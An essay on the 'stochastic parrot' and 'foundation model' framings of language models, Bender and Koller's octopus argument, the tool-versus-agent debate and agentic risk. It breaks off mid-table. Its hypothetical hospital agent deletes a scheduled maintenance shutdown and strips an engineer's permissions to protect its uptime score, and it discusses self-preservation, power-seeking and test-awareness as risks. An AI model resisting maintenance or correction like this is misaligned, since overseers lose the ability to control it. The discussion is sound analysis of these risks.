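# Stochastic parrots and foundation models: two framings of language models as tools, and the dispute over agentic risk

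## Language models, agents and the idea of a tool without goals

A language model is a computer system that learns from a large body of text to predict the next or a missing piece of text, and can then be used to generate text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. In 2021 two descriptions of language models became standard. Scholars of AI ethics called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. A group at Stanford University called it a "foundation model", an unfinished base that others adapt to many uses. Both descriptions are compatible with the view that a model is a tool with no goals of its own, and that its harms come from the people who build and use it. Other researchers worry about AI systems that act with growing independence, and about what they might do in pursuit of goals nobody meant to give them.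 Whether the tool view resolves that worry depends partly on how the systems work and partly on what people mean by "tool".

### From predicting words to answering questions

Suppose someone types "She put the kettle on the", and only three words could come next. (Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters.) The model outputs a list of probabilities, say 0.60 for "stove", 0.25 for "table" and 0.15 for "shelf". A separate step then picks one. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes "stove" for anything below 0.60, "table" from there up to 0.85, and "shelf" above that. A draw of 0.71 gives "table". The program adds "table" to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats the process to build up a paragraph. The random draw is the "stochastic" part, and it explains why the same question can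 get different answers.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over a vast amount of text and score its prediction of each next word. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, if the text continued with "stove", and −ln 0.15, or about 1.90, if it continued with "shelf". An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this over the whole body of text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the term "stochastic parrot", lists 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

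Researchers already disagree about what this stage puts into a model. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan considers the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which a good model will complete with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, the user is really asking which words are likely to follow that string, given the statistics of public text, rather than who walked on the Moon. But a model can predict those words well only if its parameters somehow contain the answer to the question about the Moon.

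A pretrained model continues text, which may not answer a person's question. Developers use fine-tuning and prompting to get it to answer. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller set of material, such as examples of helpful answers or people's ratings of the model's own answers. Prompting changes the input text and leaves the model's parameters alone. Shanahan describes a chatbot whose developers place a short, hidden script before every question. The script introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and gives a couple of sample questions with correct answers. After this script, the most likely continuation of a user's question is a correct answer.

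Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, insists on distinguishing the "bare-bones" model from the system around it. In the strict sense, Shanahan writes, the model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one, and it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. In everyday use, "language model" covers both, and much of the dispute over tools and agents comes from switching between the two meanings.

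The early definitions are also now incomplete. Bender and colleagues defined language models by their training on string prediction, which was a fair account of the field in 2021. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computation at the time of use. Some of that later training is reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting results. A model trained this way still emits one token at a time, but its training on text prediction only partly explains why it emits those tokens.

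### Agents and agentic risk

An agent is a system that takes actions over several steps in pursuit of a goal, with some independence from its user. A developer can turn a language model into an agent with a simple program that reads the model's output as commands, such as searching for something or opening a file. The program carries out each command, adds the result to the text and asks the model to continue. It repeats these steps until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

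Agency comes in degrees. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four features that raise it, especially in combination:

- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: it acts as if its makers had designed it to achieve some measurable objective;
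- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. With a more agentic system, the user gives a topic and gets a review back, and may have no say over which papers went into it. On their account, a system needs more than independence to have agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they repeat prescribed motions that affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but not agentic.

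Agentic risk is the risk that an AI system does serious harm by pursuing goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, a hospital might tell an agent to keep its appointment system online, and measure success by the share of minutes in which the system responds. The agent, which can run commands on the server, finds that an engineer has scheduled a one-hour shutdown on Sunday to install a security patch. The shutdown would lower the agent's score, so it would score higher by deleting the scheduled job, and higher still by also removing the engineer's permission to schedule another. The agent's goal, its access to the server and its ability to compare plans are enough to make it resist maintenance, even though no one asked it to.

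Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that this pattern is general. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so they expect AI agents to develop self-preservation and power-seeking as subgoals even when the original goal looks harmless. The hospital could add a rule that protects maintenance, but Bengio and colleagues compare the difficulty of such fixes to that of drafting laws without loopholes. They add that even a perfectly stated goal might fail, because training can instil a somewhat different goal that produces the same behaviour until conditions change. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a stronger claim, made by Cotra in 2022, that without specific countermeasures the most straightforward way of building advanced AI is likely to end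 in a loss of human control.

These arguments concern what capable planners would do, not how capable any given system is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape everyone's control, but were improving in relevant ones such as autonomous operation. It also reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes it harder to check whether they lack those abilities.

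### The earlier debate over tool AI and agent AI

The idea of intelligence without goals is older than the language models that made it popular. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a small organisation that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He complained that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick the driver. Both kinds of program, he wrote, begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity on the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can normally separate calculation from execution and leave out the execution. He thought that even a vastly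 intelligent system could run this way and be far safer for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute answered the same year, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, that a system which only gives advice can still go badly wrong. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system reports, with near certainty, that the patient will soon die of it. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the system has only made an accurate prediction. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops the reply that has lasted best, which is that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more profitable. If human approval takes half the time of each decision at a trading firm, better software can at most double the firm's speed, and a rival that drops the approval wins. Branwen adds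 that agents also learn better, since they can choose which data to look at and which experiments to run. Karnofsky had foreseen some of this. He wrote that anyone greedy enough to release an agent in a race for power would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theories, so the sensible remedy was security measures against such people.

Branwen grants that tools may well be safer but predicts that they will lose to agents. Events have supported his prediction, and by 2025 Bengio and colleagues could describe the leading AI companies as focused on building general-purpose agents. Language models also weakened Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. He wanted programmers to leave out the execution step, but a thin layer of software around the model now handles it, so the same model can be a tool in one product and the core of an agent in another.

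### Four things "only a tool" can mean

Someone who calls a language model "only a tool" may be making any of four claims, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

- No understanding: the system does not grasp what its words mean.
- No goals: the system has no intentions or aims of its own.
- Only recombination: the system's output rearranges pieces of its training text and adds nothing.
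- Human responsibility: people answer for what the system does.

Shanahan comes close to the claim that language models understand nothing, but he rejects the claim that they only recombine text. He writes that a bare model does not "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Yet he allows that such a model encodes knowledge of the everyday world that no encyclopaedia captures, which seems hard to explain as rearranged text. He discusses belief and knowledge, and takes no stand on meaning. He later objected that readers had more than once taken him for a reductionist.

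An AI system could, in principle, be designed to understand the world without having goals. Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, which they call Scientist AI. It would understand a great deal, and it would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to bring anything about. They propose it because they do not believe that the agents now under development are free of goals.

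Recombination is compatible with goals. Human writing is full of people who scheme, bargain and plan, so a system that only rearranged it could produce schemes and plans too. Branwen thought the danger of planning inside a mere tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 imitated agents by text prediction alone. The way these systems work also doesn't imply that they only recombine text. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a next-word predictor could in principle use words meaningfully, and that real parrots mimic sounds rather than predict words.

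Chan and colleagues fully affirm human responsibility but reject the claim that AI systems have no goals. They were answering writers who call AI agency a myth that hides the people behind the machine. They share that concern but oppose denying AI agency, because if we assume that a system cannot have agency, we will not notice when we hand our own over to it. In their view, people remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm.

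"Goals" can refer to communicative intent or to goal-directed behaviour. Bender and colleagues denied that language models have communicative intent, which is what a speaker means to get across to a listener. Chan and colleagues are concerned with goal-directed behaviour. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had no communicative intent and presumably no understanding of chess in the human sense, but it still chose moves that led towards winning. The appointment agent is in the same position. The argument for agentic risk needs only goal-directed behaviour, so a proof that language models lack communicative intent or understanding would not refute it.

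### AI ethics and AI safety around 2020

Two groups of researchers took up these claims with different worries. AI ethics researchers study present harms such as bias, labour exploitation, environmental damage and lack of accountability. Bender and colleagues are typical in asking who bears the environmental harm of training large models and whose prejudices the training text carries. AI safety researchers study how advanced systems could fail or escape human direction. Their questions come from philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, from Yudkowsky, and from technical research on problems like reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. To explain the same failure, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for the institutions and inequalities that the system has absorbed.

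AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely wrote papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. However, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also describe a dispute over priorities. Critics of AI safety say that speculation about catastrophe draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems harm today, while engineers object that calls for justice are hard to translate into changes to a model.

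## The 2020 octopus argument that text alone does not yield meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU stands for natural language understanding) that language models do not understand language, because a system trained only on the form of language has no way, even in principle, to learn its meaning. They were objecting to fellow computational linguists who wrote that models such as Google's BERT "understood" sentences or "comprehended" passages, words that journalists repeated to the public. A year later, Bender helped coin the term "stochastic parrot."

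### Form, meaning and communicative intent

Form, in their definition, is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a file or the movements of a signer's hands. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, then

M ⊆ E × I

is the set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand is to get from e back to i. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has understood it on working out which window the speaker wants open.

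A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their standing meanings, which stay constant across contexts. Standing meaning is rarely enough to recover the intent. When a photographer asks a sitter to "do a Napoleon", the sitter has to guess from the situation that this means putting a hand inside the coat. Both relations link expressions to something outside language, which need not be physical. Bender and Koller allow intents about bank accounts, computer file systems and hypothetical worlds.

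### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages over an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer A. He has never seen the things they talk about, so he could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects. One day, feeling lonely, he cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

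Small talk goes well because its purpose is mostly social and a reply need only fit what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. O can't build one because he doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. He can only imitate how B answered similar-looking messages, perhaps about mangos and nails, so he sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this reply, according to Bender and Koller because she does all the work of making sense of it, assuming that whoever sends English sentences means something by them.

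Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. To answer, O would have to connect words to things and reason about them, and Bender and Koller expect him to fail. When they prompted GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with a similar plea, one completion advised the victim to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

### The premise that carries the conclusion

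Julian Michael's 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus* argues that the octopus story is an illustration and not a test, though readers often took it for one that a clever enough system might pass. The essay quotes Bender saying much the same in an online chat at the conference. She wanted to show what is missing from O's input, and cared less about when he could fool A.

The argument needs three premises: meaning is a relation between forms and things outside language, a language model's training data contain only forms, and such data do not carry enough signal to recover the relation. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) rests the argument on the definition of meaning, so that form-only systems fail to understand "by definition". That seems slightly too quick. The definition settles what a model would have to learn, but not whether it could infer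 the things outside language from patterns in the forms. Statistical models routinely infer unobserved variables, as Michael points out. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the premise about signal.

Bender and Koller support the octopus argument with two further cases. They imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Asking it to execute a program would be ridiculous, they write, because its training data never show a program running. They also cite research in which infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief interaction with a speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

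### "Three plus five equals"

In an appendix, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to continue the words "Three plus five equals". One completion gave seven, another gave six, and a third turned into a scene between characters called Blake and Ruby. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

This prediction failed within the year. Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3, which had also learned by predicting text. Michael reports that it got the arithmetic questions right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about bears.

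How much this weakens the argument depends on what correct arithmetic shows. Bender and Koller had called arithmetic an external world into which a model must interpret language, and a model with access only to text then gave the right answers. Perhaps the model had recovered some of that world from text, in which case form carries more signal than they allowed. Or perhaps correct sums never required meaning. They had already made this kind of argument about machine translation, writing that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. That reply saves the thesis, but it means correct performance can no longer count as evidence against it, even though the paper had also claimed that a form-only system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

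Michael warns sceptics against excuses that would let them ignore any result, but he also thinks GPT-2's failure was weak evidence. A language model learns to predict likely text, which isn't always true, and people probably write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk".

### Does meaning need something outside language?

The most direct attack on the definition is *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), by the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the DeepMind researcher Felix Hill. They object that Bender and Koller assume, without demonstrating it, that reference determines meaning. People understand "justice", which has no discernible referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. Even "postage stamp" is hard to define by reference, because a stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or be larger than a house. The concept depends on the stamp's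 role, which is that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with one. On this "conceptual role" view, meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another.

They then argue that a model could learn such roles from text, because human concepts produced the text. Similarly, physicists can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, because gravity produces those movements. The reply therefore also bears on the signal premise.

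Words such as "justice", which have no concrete referent, are a weaker objection than they seem, since Bender and Koller already allow intents about abstract and imaginary worlds. The conceptual role view is a stronger objection. People had a meaningful concept of water before anyone knew it was H₂O, and Piantadosi and Hill think the octopus similarly knows some aspects of a coconut but not others, such as its appearance. Bender and Koller themselves grant that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", though only an incomplete reflection of it. Part of the dispute is therefore over whether a partial grasp of meaning counts as meaning.

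Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, goes further and treats a word's meaning as a description of the contexts in which it appears. Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, recounts a 2022 panel at which the two argued about this. Bender answered that language needs at least two people who attend to the same thing and work towards agreement on what one of them has communicated. The 2020 paper had likewise insisted that the slogan "meaning is use" refers to people's use of language in the world, not to the distribution of words in a collection of texts.

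Meaning could also depend on reference without requiring each speaker to have direct contact with the thing referred to. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or to the mathematician Peano, because they belong to a community in which those names have a history. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Mandelkern and Linzen with suggesting that models trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

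### How much can text reveal?

Michael challenges the signal premise with a second octopus example. Suppose O has worked out underwater where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what the words mean. He swims ashore, and A shows him examples of light, warm and saturated things. He can now use "lavender" correctly, though he has never been shown anything lavender. Michael thinks O must have learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender agreed in the chat that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle go a long way, though she would not say that it was easy or that such systems existed. This narrows the thesis considerably, because text may supply all but a small part of what a learner needs.

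Text may already contain some of the missing information. Programmers write unit tests, short checks that a piece of code gives the expected result, and these usually pass. A model that predicts the next token after "assertEquals(f(x)," is in effect computing f(x). Bender and Koller had considered this and argued that the learner would need a built-in ability to identify and interpret the tests, which would amount to partial grounding. Michael doubts that a learner needs much built in to spot such a regular pattern.

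Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the question into mathematics. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ. Their idealised learner never sees values, but it may ask as often as it likes whether two expressions have the same one:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

They count the learner as successful if a second program can use the learner's representations of any two expressions to determine, with no further questions, whether the expressions are equal in a given context.

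When every expression has the same value wherever it validly occurs, the learner can always succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each equals the target expression, and records the position of the first that does. If the list begins with the digits 0 to 9, "3+5" and "2+6" both match "8", the ninth entry. Both get the number nine, so the learner can tell that they are equal without knowing what eight is.

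This method fails for variables, because the value of x depends on the rest of the program. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which a symbol M stands for a hidden number that may be infinite, and programs print whether some finite number n is less than M. The learner can try larger and larger n until it finds a finite M. If M is infinite, the search never ends, and no finite set of answers rules out a larger finite value. Exact emulation is uncomputable in such cases.

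They take this to strengthen Bender and Koller's doubts about unit tests. They make no strong claim about natural language, but expect its added complexity to make it, if anything, harder to understand than code. Exact emulation is a demanding standard, however, since a learner can fall short of it and still get a great deal right. Bender and Koller would not accept even exact emulation as understanding, because knowing that "3+5" and "2+6" are equal doesn't connect either expression to anything outside the language.

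Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, said in October 2020 that no one had shown understanding to be out of reach for language models. Luohan Academy's 2023 interview *Chris Potts* quotes his conclusion that "we have no reason to think that language models cannot" achieve it. Replying to a different critic of language models, he also rejected the assumption that a machine must learn as humans do to reach the same end state, which weakens the evidence from children. By 2023 he thought that models were learning a mapping from linguistic forms to human concepts. But he attributed part of the progress to sensory and contextual data and to training on human ratings, so the models that impressed him were no longer learning from form alone.

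Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that a system could conceivably learn meaning if developers add grounding data to linguistic form, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. In 2026 Bender conceded that models of images and text may meet the definition, in a very thin sense. Researchers have also begun to examine the internal representations of text-trained models directly, which may settle more of the dispute than thought experiments can.

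### What follows about goals

Chen, Grimm and colleagues observe in *Machine understanding* that people use evidence about machine understanding to make claims about safety. In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering a speaker's intent from an expression. Whether a system understands in this sense is a separate question from whether it steers towards an outcome. Their definitions therefore don't support the inference that a system that means nothing by its words also wants nothing, and they don't draw that inference themselves.

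The octopus in the thought experiment has goals. He wants company, so he cuts the cable and impersonates B, all without understanding English. His loneliness is part of the story's setup and doesn't come from anything he overheard, so the example gives no reason to think that predicting text produces goals. It does show that a system can deceive people without knowing what its words refer to.

The octopus argument gives some reason to doubt that a bare text predictor can have goals, since a system with no idea what "server" refers to can hardly aim to keep one running. The argument is much weaker against an agent that runs commands and sees the results, because such an agent has the inputs and outputs that the imagined Java model lacked. Bender and Koller say explicitly that their arguments do not apply to systems trained on tasks other than language modelling. And, as with Deep Blue, goal-directed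 behaviour may not need understanding at all.

Two replies to the paper address agency, and they disagree. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) rejects the octopus as a disproof of understanding but argues that it points to a real gap, since a language model "has no will or intent of its own" and responds only when prompted. That described how people used models at the time, but software that keeps prompting a model changes this. Piantadosi and Hill think large models probably plan implicitly as they produce text. They support this judgement with some evidence that models represent situations and beliefs, but do not claim to have demonstrated it.

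Bender has connected meaning with agency when discussing chatbots. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced lines for a *New York Times* reporter about hacking any system on the internet. Weil reports that Bender contrasted two responses. One treats the chatbot as an agent with ill will, which she called the Terminator fantasy, and the other recognises a technology that encourages people to imagine such an agent. Her argument about meaning supports the second as a reading of the words, because a sentence about hacking is poor evidence of an intention to hack. But the argument doesn't predict what the same model would do with access to a network. Potts's more generous view of the models isn't reassuring either, since he thinks that having semantics makes them no more reliably trustworthy than people. At the 2022 panel Bender also objected to what developers choose to build, complaining that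 too much effort goes into autonomous machines rather than useful tools for humans.

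## The 2021 paper that called language models stochastic parrots

In March 2021, eight months after the octopus paper, Bender published a broader critique of language models with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* spends most of its fourteen pages on the question of size. The four define "stochastic parrot" in a single passage about why readers find machine-written text convincing. The argument that models have no access to meaning comes from Bender and Koller, and much of the rest of the paper does not depend on it.

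### What large models cost

Bender and colleagues begin with energy use. They cite an estimate that developing one large model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The figure is a poor guide to ordinary training because it includes an automated search through many designs for the best one. Bender and colleagues write that one training run of a basic BERT model uses as much energy as a flight across America. The researchers behind the 284-tonne figure also estimated that raising a standard score for English-to-German translation by just 0.1 took about $150,000 of computing.

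The main complaint in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is that the people harmed by the climate effects of large English models are mostly not the people who use them. Rising seas threaten the Maldives and floods had just hit 800,000 people in Sudan, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that each step in collecting training text favours people who are already well represented. OpenAI built GPT-2's data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick web pages resembling GPT-2's data, so the earlier selection carried over. Another dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. This removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages on which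 LGBTQ people use such words about themselves.

Training data also becomes outdated. Social movements change how people describe events, as Black Lives Matter did on Wikipedia, but a model trained earlier keeps the older descriptions. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much data as they can document. These arguments do not depend on whether language models understand the text they produce.

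### The garden path and the parrot

Bender and colleagues also worry about wasted research. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and much work went into measuring how well such models did on tests of language understanding. High scores can mislead because the tests may contain accidental cues. If the wrong answers contain "not" more often than the right ones, for example, a model can do well by avoiding "not". Other researchers had removed such cues and shown how much the models relied on them.

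Bender and colleagues conclude that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in these tasks. The cue experiments support this for particular models and tests. For language models in general, the conclusion depends on the argument from the octopus paper, which they cite at this point.

The parrot passage starts with an example from GPT-3. Given a short prompt about the Russian mercenary group Wagner, the model continued in question-and-answer form with a detailed biography of the group's leader. Bender and colleagues call such text only "seemingly coherent" because, as with the octopus's messages, the coherence comes from readers, who form a picture of a writer's beliefs and intentions even when there is no writer.

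"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that a language model's text is based on communicative intent, a "model of the world" or any idea of what the reader is thinking. In a famous sentence, it describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" seen in training, according to probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot."

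Bender and colleagues support the first denial by arguing that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine is unable to share them. This supports their claims about intent and about the reader, but not their claim that there is no model of the world, since a weather-forecasting program contains such a model and never shares a thought with anyone. To deny a world model, they need the premise that text alone carries too little signal, which critics of the octopus argument attacked.

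The second sentence doesn't specify how long the stitched "sequences" are. If they can be single tokens, the description fits any text at all, including a new proof. If they are phrases or whole passages, researchers can check whether models do this.

Neither sentence is about goals in the sense that matters for agentic risk. The closest the paper comes is a footnote about developers putting a model inside a larger system that steers its output towards a chosen style or topic. Bender and colleagues write that this steering isn't communicative intent, though someone might call it an intention. They add that one clear way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

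Suppose an airline promises to honour whatever its chatbot tells passengers about refunds. The airline is now accountable for the answers, so by this test they may well count as communication, although the software hasn't changed. The test is about arrangements between people. It may be good for deciding whose word a passenger can rely on, but it can't show whether a system steers towards an outcome.

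### Harms that pass through people

The first harms on Bender and colleagues' list come from bias. A model trained on text that treats doctors as men will produce more text like it. People publish that text, readers absorb it, and developers collect it as training data for the next model. Openly abusive output does the same damage more severely. When a model is part of a search engine or a system that classifies people, its biases can affect decisions about people who never learn that a model was involved.

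Someone could also misuse a model to write term papers, or to fill a message board with invented extremists so that a recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. Fluent translation can hide mistakes. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated "good morning" in his Facebook post as "attack them". People can extract personal information that a model has memorised, and larger models are more vulnerable to this.

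In all these cases, the harm happens because a person believes, publishes, deploys or exploits the text. Neither the list nor the recommendations that follow it include a system that acts on its own to pursue an aim its makers didn't intend. The closest example is a footnote about a GPT-3 bot that someone had released on Reddit, which Bender and colleagues treat as misuse by people who aren't concerned with whether the text is true.

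The recommendations are mostly about planning. Researchers should weigh environmental and financial costs first, document their data, and consult the people a system may affect. Before building anything, they should hold a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that the project has failed and works out why. Bender and colleagues also consider the objection that larger models improve automatic captions for deaf people. They reply that the largest models were too slow for live captions, and that there may be other ways to improve captioning. If large models proved necessary, perhaps developers could watermark generated text and governments could regulate its use.

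The paper does not rule out agentic risk. A pre-mortem could well turn up a failure of that kind, and its conclusion includes a warning that applications that "aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". The paper's omission of agentic risk is understandable, because the systems it discussed in 2021 mostly produced text for people to read. But anyone who cites it to show that AI systems cannot pursue dangerous goals is adding that claim themselves.

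### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

The paper was in the news before its conference presentation because of a dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell jointly led the Ethical AI team. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied that she would agree a date to leave unless Google met her conditions, which included telling her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She also emailed colleagues to criticise the company's record on diversity.

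Google replied in early December that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had sent the paper for review only a day before the deadline, and that it ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. The published version discusses energy-efficient hardware and model compression, though it may differ from the draft Google reviewed.

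Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and said she had tried to speak up about Gebru's dismissal and about racial and gender inequity. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In slides for a 2022 talk, Bender credits three other contributors who are not listed as authors.

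The dispute made the paper famous, but may have done less to popularize the phrase. Bender keeps a selected list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, on her university website. Seven of its 34 items date from before the conference, and their headlines are mostly about Gebru, Google and the ethics of AI. Only three of the 34 headlines contain the phrase. The first is in Spanish, from September 2021, and the other two are from November 2023 and January 2024, after ChatGPT gave the public something to apply it to. Headlines are a crude measure, since the articles may well have used the phrase earlier.

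By 2026, the phrase "stochastic parrots" was becoming separated from its source. *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), in El País, is an interview with Bender and Hanna, a sociologist who resigned from Google after Gebru's departure. It credits Bender with one study that coined the phrase and another that led to Gebru losing her job, but these are the same paper.

### Where the phrase came from, and what Bender says it means

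In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, which she posted on Medium in May 2026, Bender traces the phrase to two earlier expressions. The philosopher Regina Rini wrote of a "statistical parrot", and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI systems that pursue the wrong objective, used "randomized parrots" in an email. Since Russell is an AI safety researcher, his part in the phrase's history is a reason not to assume that everyone who talks about parrots thinks the danger is imaginary.

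In the same post, Bender says the phrase is a description, not a hypothesis. She adds that she and her co-authors never applied it to "AI" and that its target was people's conduct.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" fits how developers trained language models at the time, on linguistic form alone. But "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also denies that any model of the world underlies their output. Evidence could count against that denial, which makes it a hypothesis as well as a description. For example, researchers might find a usable map of a city inside a model trained only on written directions.

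*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) sets aside the original intent of the term "stochastic parrot" and defines a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis": that statistics about which tokens occur together, surface syntax and similar patterns can ultimately explain everything a model does. This is a stronger claim than the one in the 2021 paper, so refuting it would not refute some of that paper's argument.

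Strictly speaking, the paper calls only language models parrots, and never applies the label to "AI", a word it uses elsewhere. Journalists have been less careful. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) credits her with inventing the term for chatbots such as ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2021. But the paper doesn't keep entirely to language models either, because its footnote on accountability also denies communicative intent to the system around the model.

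The third clarification has the most support in the paper. The parrot passage explains a habit of readers, the recommendations are for researchers, and the harms come from what people do with the output. Even so, this argument about people's conduct relies on a claim about machines, because readers are mistaken to find meaning in a model's output only if the output has none.

Bender's recent work is still mainly about people's conduct. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie object to describing automated systems as agents because this obscures the actions of the people who build and use them. In a follow-up newsletter, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), they recommend wording that assigns agency to people rather than systems.

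Their advice would change the earlier example from "the agent deleted the maintenance job" to "the hospital ran a program that deleted the maintenance job". This makes it clearer who is responsible but less clear why the program chose that step, which the hospital would need to know to prevent a repeat. Chan and colleagues worried about this kind of loss when they objected to denying that AI systems have agency.

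Bender has also gone further than the 2021 paper on catastrophic risk. In the interview with El Español, she says that people who warn that AI will kill everyone and people who promise that it will solve every problem are telling the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and close at hand. She calls this a fiction that helps to sell the technology. The warnings may well help to sell it, but her argument about motives doesn't settle whether they are true.

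### Seven claims under one slogan

In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, published on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, the researcher David Manheim tried to separate the claims people make when they call a model a stochastic parrot. He identifies seven and rates how sound each was when people first made it and how sound it was in 2026.

| Version | What it claims about language models | At first | In 2026 |
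|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only follow statistics about which token comes after which | Never alive | Dead |
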